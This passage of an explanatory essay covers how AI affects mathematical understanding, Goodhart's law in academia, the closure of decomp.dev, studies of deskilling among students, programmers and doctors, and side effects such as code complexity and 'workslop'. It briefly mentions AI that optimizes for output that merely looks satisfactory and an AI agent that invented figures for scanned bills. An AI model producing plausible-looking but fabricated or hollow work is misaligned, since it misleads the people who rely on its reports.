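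Searching for an answer can teach a lot even when the search fails. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), and the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which always rose by 6. This got him no closer to a proof, but when he later met the topic in class, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

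### Goodhart's law

Universities can't measure understanding directly, so they count proofs. This exposes them to *Goodhart's law*, usually stated in Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975.

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) applies the law to his own field. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to develop theories, understand the world and train their successors. Progress on one of these goals has usually brought progress on the others, so any of them could stand in for the rest. If mathematicians pursue one goal too hard, progress on it can stop bringing progress on the others.

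Tao gives two reasons why AI makes this more likely. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it can easily score well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements they can easily demonstrate and publicize. The first reason is weaker when Lean checks the proof, because a proof that only looks right will fail, but Lean can't check whether anyone learns anything from a correct one.

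A person using an AI can reach the stated goal and miss the real one even if nobody is chasing a number, the situation Goodhart's law usually describes. A mathematician who doesn't care about publication counts may ask an AI for a proof out of curiosity, and still miss what they would have learned by searching for it themselves.

Proof was a sensible measure for a long time. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) suggests that proof became so important because it was the only way to check intuition on a large scale. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition, because mathematicians would not trust the claims without proof.

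### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out how rewards affect a job with several parts in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides attention between one task that the employer can measure and another that the employer can't. The worker's pay is

pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured output

If two tasks compete for a worker's hours and only one is measured, any bonus for that task draws attention away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

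Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and that, without a bonus, they have no reason to favour measured tasks over unmeasured ones. They show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, it can be best to pay no bonus for the measured part.

AI can strengthen the incentive a bonus creates, even if the bonus stays the same. Suppose a university pays $1,000 for each proof. A mathematician who needs ten hours per proof earns $100 an hour from the bonus, and one who needs an hour with AI earns $1,000. Writing an explanation for other people earns nothing, but each hour spent on it now means giving up $1,000 instead of $100. The bonus also used to reward understanding indirectly, because the same ten hours of work produced both the proof and the understanding. When AI produces the proof without the understanding, the bonus rewards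 only the proof.

Mathematicians' careers depend on proofs much as if universities paid for each one. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, cites Gowers, who spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book in which experts introduce their fields. Gowers said that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, makes people feel freer to take on such projects. Someone still looking for a permanent job might reasonably have written more papers instead.

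Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers, so that a strong bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. A human-AI team could do this by having the AI find proofs and paying a person a fixed salary to explain them. This works for an explanation, which one person can write for everyone else, but each student has to acquire understanding themselves.

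### Correct proofs that teach little

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that besides certainty, a good proof shows a reader which steps mattered most, which ideas were new, and whether the method might apply elsewhere. Experienced mathematicians also use such clues to judge whether an argument is plausible before they check it, which Klowden and Tao compare to a sense of smell. They warn that an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

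A formal check can also certify the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but someone translating it for a computer might allow zero by mistake. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI could produce a valid, certified proof that the translated statement is false. Anyone who knows the theorem would spot this mistake, but a similar slip in a definition could be much harder to find in a long formal proof.

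The difficulty of proofs had another unstated benefit. When a proof took months, mathematicians mostly worked on problems their colleagues found interesting, and they rarely had to define "interesting". Klowden and Tao fear a flood of AI-generated papers that are correct and new but don't help their authors or readers develop intuition.

### What has to happen after a proof

Tao asks what people want when they say they want a problem solved. He starts with finding a proof and keeps adding whatever would still be missing, until he has five stages:

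| Stage | What may still be missing |
|---|---|
| Generating a proof | The proof may be wrong |
| Verifying it | Nobody may understand it |
| Explaining it | Other mathematicians may not accept or use it |
| Publishing it and winning acceptance | Students and people in other fields may not be able to use it |
| Working it into the standard theory and textbooks | – |

According to Tao, generating proofs was the only explicit goal. The other stages mostly happened anyway, because proofs arrived slowly enough for people to read them. If AI speeds up the first two stages but the number of human readers stays the same, unread proofs pile up, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Untested hypotheses pile up in the same way in laboratories that use AI.

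The last stage matters to people who never read research papers. Tao said in his congress lecture that engineers and physicists look for mathematics in textbooks, and that AI owes much of its success in mathematics to centuries of such textbooks. The Simons Foundation summarizes the lecture in *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*.

Better AI writing would help with the third stage, and Tao expects it to come. But he thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful intermediate step or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers. An AI that makes the easy and hard steps equally smooth removes those clues.

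Tao proposes that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider even a computer-verified proof incomplete if no human could explain it.

### The dispute among mathematicians

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, a question that was one of the Millennium Prize problems. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text.

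Gamburd contrasts this with work on the same problem by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. So using AI doesn't by itself prevent people from following the work closely enough to explain it.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics. But they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Teachers, for example, often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. New ideas also need people who will simplify them, connect them to older work and pass them on. The medallists complain that rushed announcements leave no time to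 write up results properly or credit earlier work.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a verified AI proof as another tool of this kind, and thinks people can decide later which parts are worth understanding.

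Nguyen's argument is a good one, although his employer competes to solve such problems. For decades, mathematicians have proved theorems that hold if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. One of them guarantees that Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers, published in 1976, always gives the right answer. When Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in November 2026, all these theorems became unconditional, and they would be just as true if nobody understood the proof. Under Tao's rule, such a result would be withheld until someone could explain it, even though others could already build on it safely.

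People can also come to understand a proof after it has been found. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified and clarified a proof whose main ideas came from AI. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians once argued over computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, but eventually developed standards for trusting them. Still, people have to want to do the work of clarifying a proof, and it brings less prestige than being first to prove something. They may also be less keen to explain a machine's idea than their own.

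Gowers did not sign the declaration, though he agrees with much of it. He has had free and early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means of doing so, while others mainly want understanding and value solving problems as a way to get it. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics and doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. A problem-solver whose problem an AI has just solved loses the pleasure or achievement of solving it, as well as the understanding.

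In the other response in *Proofs and Prompts*, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he notes that universities and journals spent decades rewarding output, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming extremely good at producing output. He also sees no reason to have expected large companies to share mathematicians' goals.

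One possible remedy for the problem Doğan criticizes doesn't depend on the companies. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea and may start with a simple attempt that fails. He admits that no software like Lean will ever check them. That makes them harder to count, but perhaps also harder to mass-produce for a score.

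The declaration contains no data on whether mathematicians understand less than they used to, so its warning is a prediction. The warning is strongest about students and the people who explain results, because a list of solved problems would not show a decline in either. The argument that AI should not solve famous problems at all is weaker, since people can use a true theorem immediately and study its proof for years.

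### Three things that writing used to do

Other kinds of work combine several purposes too. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, distinguish three reasons to care how someone produced a text:

| Function | Example | Who loses if AI writes the text | When they notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidentiary*: the text is evidence of something about its author | An essay shows what a student knows | Teachers, employers and others who judge people by what they write | Usually at once |
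| *Formative*: writing it changes the author | Writing the essay develops the student's thinking | The author, especially a beginner, and later the community | Slowly |
| *Constitutive*: the way it came about is part of what it is | An apology matters partly because the sender thought about the other person's hurt | The recipient, or an author who wanted to take part | Often only after learning how it came about |

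Someone who wants only a useful text loses nothing if an AI writes an equally good one. With a bus timetable, for example, it doesn't matter whether the author grew as a person by writing it.

When AI makes good essays weaker evidence of understanding, it can affect even students who never use it. Suppose half the students in a class understand the material and always write good essays, while only 10% of the others do. If a student hands in a good essay, there is a 91% chance that they understand the material. If AI lets 80% of the others hand in good essays, that chance falls to 56%, so a student who wrote the same essay without AI gets less credit for it.

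Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call the separation of a text from the work behind it *first-order decoupling*. It can lead to *second-order decoupling*, in which purposes that one practice used to serve together are no longer served together. People who never had to agree on why they valued the practice then have to choose which purpose matters. In 2011, for example, while President Obama was abroad, he authorized a machine to sign a bill. A machine can do this if a signature only confirms the president's decision, but not if signing in person is part of making the law. Nobody had to settle that question while presidents signed by hand. The White House relied on a legal opinion that the decision was what mattered.

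A repair may restore one function and not another. An oral exam shows what a student knows but doesn't give the student practice building and revising a written argument. A chatbot that asks probing questions may help the student learn, but it won't show the teacher what the student can do alone. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to repair the evidentiary function (showing what students know and can do) first, because teachers and employers notice its loss immediately and have the power to respond.

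They also expect some institutions to decide that the lost function never mattered. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, a family used to gather around the hearth, and somebody had to chop the wood and tend the fire. Once central heating supplied the warmth, the hearth looked like an inefficient heater. Similarly, a journal that can no longer tell who did the thinking behind a paper might decide to judge only the paper.

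This is also a prediction, and abandoning an old function can be the right choice. For example, the mathematician Daniel Litt has proposed awarding PhDs mainly for demonstrated expertise, even if AI produced the results in the thesis. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that students would still learn and have to prove what they know. But a thesis would no longer have to be the student's own discovery.

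### The closure of decomp.dev

A group of hobbyists who *decompile* video games reached a similar point in October 2026. Decompiling means rebuilding readable source code from the finished program. Some hobbyists want to run old games on new machines or modify them, while others look for glitches that help them finish a game faster. Decompiling a medium-sized game could take several people years. The website decomp.dev tracked how much of each game they had decompiled.

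On 15 October the site's founder, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site was closing. In the statement, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), Encounter said the rising percentage had helped people stay motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. With AI, Encounter said, it had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who just wanted to see the number rise. Some copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them, without contributing to the originals.

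While the work was slow, the percentage indicated how much people had learned about a game and how well they were working together, as well as measuring lines of code. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter insists that the main purpose of decompilation was to find out how games work. With AI, people could release a PC version of a game without understanding its code. Such a version may run at a basic level, but its makers can't easily add new features.

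Encounter doesn't blame AI as such, and says it can greatly speed up decompilation when people guide it and review the code. Many players also just want to run an old game on their computer, and AI has helped them reach that goal sooner. The people who lost something are those who wanted to study the game or enjoyed working on it together. The size of their loss is unclear because the evidence is mainly one founder's account. The closure was also only partial. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, reports that the site stopped accepting new projects and turned off its public index, but continued to track existing projects.

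### The AI, the metric or the division of labour

These failures have different causes, and the way to find the cause is to ask what would fix the problem.

Some of these failures come from the AI, and a better AI would remove them. If an AI proves the wrong version of Fermat's theorem, or hides the difficult step of a proof under smooth prose, it has done its own part of the job badly. The AI agent that invented figures for scanned bills failed in the same way. Developers can train models to flag doubtful translations and difficult steps, and users can check for such faults.

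Other failures come from the metric and would remain even if the AI were perfect. A flawless AI would raise the percentages on decomp.dev even faster, and would produce even more papers for a university that counts them. The remedy is to reward something else, as Sanderson proposes, or to weaken the reward, as in the multitask model. The AI companies' interest in famous problems is another example, because a solved problem is good publicity whether or not anyone understands the solution.

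Failures that come from how the work is divided would remain even if the AI were perfect and the finished work were measured perfectly. If a student hands in homework written by an expert ghostwriter, the answers are correct and well explained, but the student has learned nothing. The same is true if an AI writes the homework. The remedy is to decide which steps a person needs to do for their own benefit, and to leave those steps to them even though the AI would do them better.

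Many real cases have more than one cause. In the invented example, the mathematician with ten proofs and half a unit of understanding could get back to one unit if the AI's explanations taught twice as much per hour. A university that rewarded understanding would also give the mathematician a reason to spend most of the day studying. If the AI keeps improving and nothing else changes, its faults will shrink, but people will have even less reason to do the work that used to teach them.

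## What delegating to AI does to human skill

People build and keep skills by doing the work, so when they hand it to an AI, they can lose skill as well as understanding. The human-AI combination depends on the person's skill, unlike most other benefits that AI can separate from a task. In the routing example, if the doctor's accuracy on the cases the AI is unsure about fell below about 71% because of years of seeing fewer patients, the system would do worse than the doctor once did alone, even though the AI had not gotten worse.

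### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator watched it. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which often meant taking over when the automatic system failed.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Operators who only watch an automated process gradually lose this skill. But they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens.

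Bainbridge also warned that the damage could come late. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Many senior doctors and programmers likewise learned their work before AI could do much of it, so the results of today's human-AI teams may partly depend on training that the next generation won't get. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, in which a novice never becomes good.

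### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

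| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each figure for the two AI groups is the average for students without AI plus the trial's estimated effect. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by nearly half but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and did not significantly change exam scores.

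The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its mistakes were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" Practice scores also counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to ask. Despite their lower exam scores, students who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

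The trial can't show whether the tutor avoided this loss because it withheld answers or because it had correct solutions to work from.

### Ten minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. They ran three randomized experiments in which 1,222 adults recruited online worked on fractions or reading comprehension. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it could give full answers. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more to solve alone.

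People solved more problems while they had the AI, but fewer once it was gone:

| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, no pretest | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, with pretest | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 10% against 7%.

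The 17-point gap in the experiment without a pretest is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could get the answers from it and stay in the study. This rule excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. When the researchers instead screened people on fractions before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 6 points.

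A more likely explanation is that the people without AI had practised more, since people don't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the fractions experiment with a pretest, one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. People who had used AI were also less willing to try. In all three experiments they skipped more problems, and this increase was about half as large as the fall in correct answers. Pay did not depend on the answers, so people might persist more when something is at stake.

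How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the same experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

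### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

All 26 programmers with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. Those with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, too close to count as a real difference. On the quiz, the programmers with AI scored about 50% and the others about 65%, according to a chart published by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works.

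The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they got more practice. People who supervise AI-written code especially need this skill.

Seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes on the tasks. Four who had the AI write everything scored 39% and finished only 2.5 minutes sooner. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, but the difference matches the one between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

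### Do experts lose skill?

The students and programmers were still learning, but there is also evidence of deskilling among experts. The best known comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% with it off.

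The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is an observational result that comes from comparing different patients at different times. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, although in randomized trials AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. One possible reason is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

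They also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time for reasons unrelated to AI. But that makes it also unlikely that the doctors lost much skill because of AI. If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a better explanation than lost skill, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and focused without AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

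| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but it almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the doctors with lower detection rates did few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors showed no significant loss, though the margin of error includes a fall of about five points. This study was not randomized either.

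In a longer and more encouraging study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in what they detected without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients improved, even without AI. The research team included developers of the AI system, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

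The evidence that AI can keep learners from building a skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it takes skill away from experts.

### Does the lost skill matter?

People can do without some skills. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less as AI improves, and they left questions about writing code out of their quiz.

People can also gain new skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work centred on building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also said they had learned new skills with AI, but these are self-reports, and people can misjudge how much they have learned, as the Turkish students did.

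Losing a skill still matters if people need it when the AI fails, or need it to learn something else. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle, but a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Choudhuri's developers need their skills for when the AI fails, because it can produce work faster than it can reliably judge it, so people have to judge it themselves.

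### Does the loss last?

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, as did the experiments with Turkish students and Trio programmers, so none of these studies shows whether people later catch up. A programmer who learned little about Trio in half an hour could learn it the following week.

There is some evidence that the effect can last longer, from a 2025 randomized trial by André Barcaui that Liu and colleagues cite. Undergraduates in the trial who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses in performance. Even a loss that people could make up in a day becomes serious if they use AI the same way every day and never practise without it.

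### AI that teaches

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to do mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got no help, and about as much as those who got the tutors' hints.

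The order of practice problems can also affect how much students learn. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes an experiment in which all students had the same AI tutor, but only some got a personalized sequence of questions. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Because both groups had the tutor, this difference shows the benefit of personalizing the sequence, not the benefit of having a tutor.

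In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added AI tutoring to mathematics software that has students master each step before moving on. Students did better on a later test, mostly on material they had practised, but the gains were marginally statistically significant. The researchers conclude that AI tutoring depends on a structure that helps students learn from their mistakes.

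A tutor that withholds answers works only if students can't easily get them elsewhere. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a staff member were in the room to stop students from opening other programs. At home, a student who tires of hints can ask another chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that teaching modes will help more than a little, and want developers to train AI systems to support people's long-term abilities.

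### When a short-term gain costs more than it is worth

Suppose a trainee does 1,000 tasks, getting 70% right alone or 90% right with AI. Using AI from the start produces 200 more correct results. The trainee then does 4,000 tasks as a qualified worker, using AI whenever it is available. How well the worker does depends on how they trained:

| | Trained without AI | Trained with AI |
|---|---|---|
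| Tasks right when working alone | 90% | 80% |
| AI mistakes caught | 60% | 30% |

Using AI in training does more harm than good if

later tasks × (share done alone × 0.10 + share done with AI × AI's error rate × 0.30) > 200

where 0.10 is the loss in accuracy when working alone and 0.30 is the fall in the share of AI mistakes caught. The left side gives the number of extra mistakes later:

| Later tasks done alone | Extra mistakes if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | Extra mistakes if the AI is wrong 20% of the time |
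|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 240 |
| 10% | 94 | 256 |
| 50% | 230 | 320 |
| All | 400 | 400 |

With the more reliable AI, the loss outweighs the gain only if the worker does more than about 41% of later tasks alone. With the less reliable AI, it outweighs the gain even if the worker never works alone, because so many of the AI's mistakes get through.

The example counts all mistakes equally. If a qualified worker's mistake does four times as much harm as a trainee's, perhaps because nobody else checks the work, even the 60 extra mistakes in the first row outweigh the early gain. But the table also assumes that the skill gap never closes. If the worker caught up after 1,000 of the later tasks, the extra mistakes would never exceed 100, and training with AI would be better in every row as long as all mistakes were equally harmful.

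At school, the early gain has almost no value because nobody needs a student's answers to practice problems, so any lasting loss of skill leaves the student worse off. If the Turkish students' practice answers had been as valuable as their exam answers, the chatbot's 13.7-point gain in practice would have outweighed the later 5.4-point loss until they had solved about two and a half later problems alone for every practice problem.

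People can use AI for some tasks and do others without it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended, for similar reasons, that pilots minimize their use of autopilot. If the trainee in the example could keep the full skill by doing a quarter of the early tasks without AI, they would get 50 fewer correct results, a smaller loss than in any row of the table. The amount of practice needed will differ between jobs. People who use the most reliable systems may need the most deliberate practice, because their work gives them the fewest chances to practise.

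## Side effects measured in workplaces and science

Lost skill is one harmful side effect of AI that a count of finished tasks doesn't measure. Studies of programmers, doctors, writers and scientists have found others by measuring a second outcome alongside the one AI was supposed to improve. An organization can miss such an effect because it appears later, falls on people whose work nobody is measuring, or appears only when many people use AI in the same way.

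### Code that gets harder to change

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once while the programmer supervises. They matched 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much the two groups changed over the same months. If warnings rose by 50 in projects with Cursor and by 20 in the others, they would attribute the extra 30 to Cursor. This is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

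The target was speed, and in the first month projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The side effect was on code quality, which the researchers measured with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. Warnings about possible faults rose by 30%, a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

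Much of this happened because the projects now had more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9% more complex. Their model also suggests that, after the early gain in speed, complex code slows down whoever maintains the project. But complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit completely, and it rose by much less. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

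Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, did a similar analysis of agents that write whole batches of changes on their own, with data up to November 2025. They separated projects that had shown no sign of using an AI code editor from those that already used one:

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
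| Saved changes to the code | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already had an AI editor became more complex without a clear gain in speed. These estimates are less certain than they look, because warnings and complexity sometimes differed between the two groups even before the agents were introduced. Complexity scores also measure how hard code is for a person to read, so high scores may matter less if AI agents do the later maintenance too.

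Giving AI agents written instructions may reduce the complexity they add to code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the same projects kept such instructions alongside their code, such as coding standards or rules about what an agent may do. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Both groups sped up. The instructions may have limited the complexity the agents added, but teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways or use better models, so the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

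A software company could easily detect this side effect by running a program like SonarQube every month, starting before it adopts AI, and comparing the teams that use agents with those that don't. The comparison has to last longer than two months, because a two-month trial of Cursor would have shown the full speed gain but missed the later slowdown.

### Work passed to someone else

In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) recount in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that AI had saved people time in writing such reports, but the maintainers were losing time to a flood of reports that rarely identified a real problem.

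Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied GitHub's 2021 launch of an early version of its coding assistant, Copilot. At first Copilot officially supported only five programming languages, so the researchers compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in seven others. The target improved, with 18% more lines of code in the supported languages, but contributors had to revise their submissions 2.4% more before the projects accepted them.

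The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more changes to the code, while the most active quarter, who do much of the reviewing, reviewed 6.5% more submissions and made 19% fewer changes of their own. The increase in reviewing was only weakly significant and probably doesn't explain all of the fall in coding. This group had averaged 166 reviews and 976 changes a year, so they did about ten more reviews but made well over 100 fewer changes. Each review may have taken longer, or they may have cut back for other reasons. The AI was far weaker than today's.

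AI can also help review code, but that doesn't necessarily reduce the maintainers' work. In February 2025, GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on submitted code, though a human maintainer still decides whether to accept it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who did not. Code from human contributors went through slightly faster when the AI had reviewed it, so a project that tracked only speed would have seen an improvement. But the maintainers who used it had 10% more submissions to review, with 14% more comments on each. The extra submissions from people faded after about a month, while those from bots, mostly simple programs that follow fixed rules, kept growing. Maintainers chose whether to use the AI reviewer, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

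The same thing happens with office documents. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. *Workslop*, a survey of 962 American desk workers, found that 38% had received such work from colleagues. They estimated that dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month. Just over half of the workers admitted to sending some themselves.

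Averaged over everyone surveyed, the loss is about 1.3 hours per worker per month. That is much less than the seven hours a week that scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI saved them, though both figures are self-reported estimates and the two groups do different work. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had written what they received. Their answers are better evidence that the problem is common than of how much time it wastes.

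A company that asks only the senders will overestimate the benefit. The total saving is

time the sender saves − number of recipients × extra time each recipient needs

If AI saves someone 30 minutes on a report, but five colleagues each need ten extra minutes to make sense of it, the company loses 20 minutes. To detect this, a manager could record how often people send work back or redo it, and how long reviews take, before and after the company adopts AI. The manager can do this because the sender and the recipients work for the same employer, whereas the people who sent bad reports to cURL never had to count the maintainers' time.

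### Fuller medical notes and larger bills

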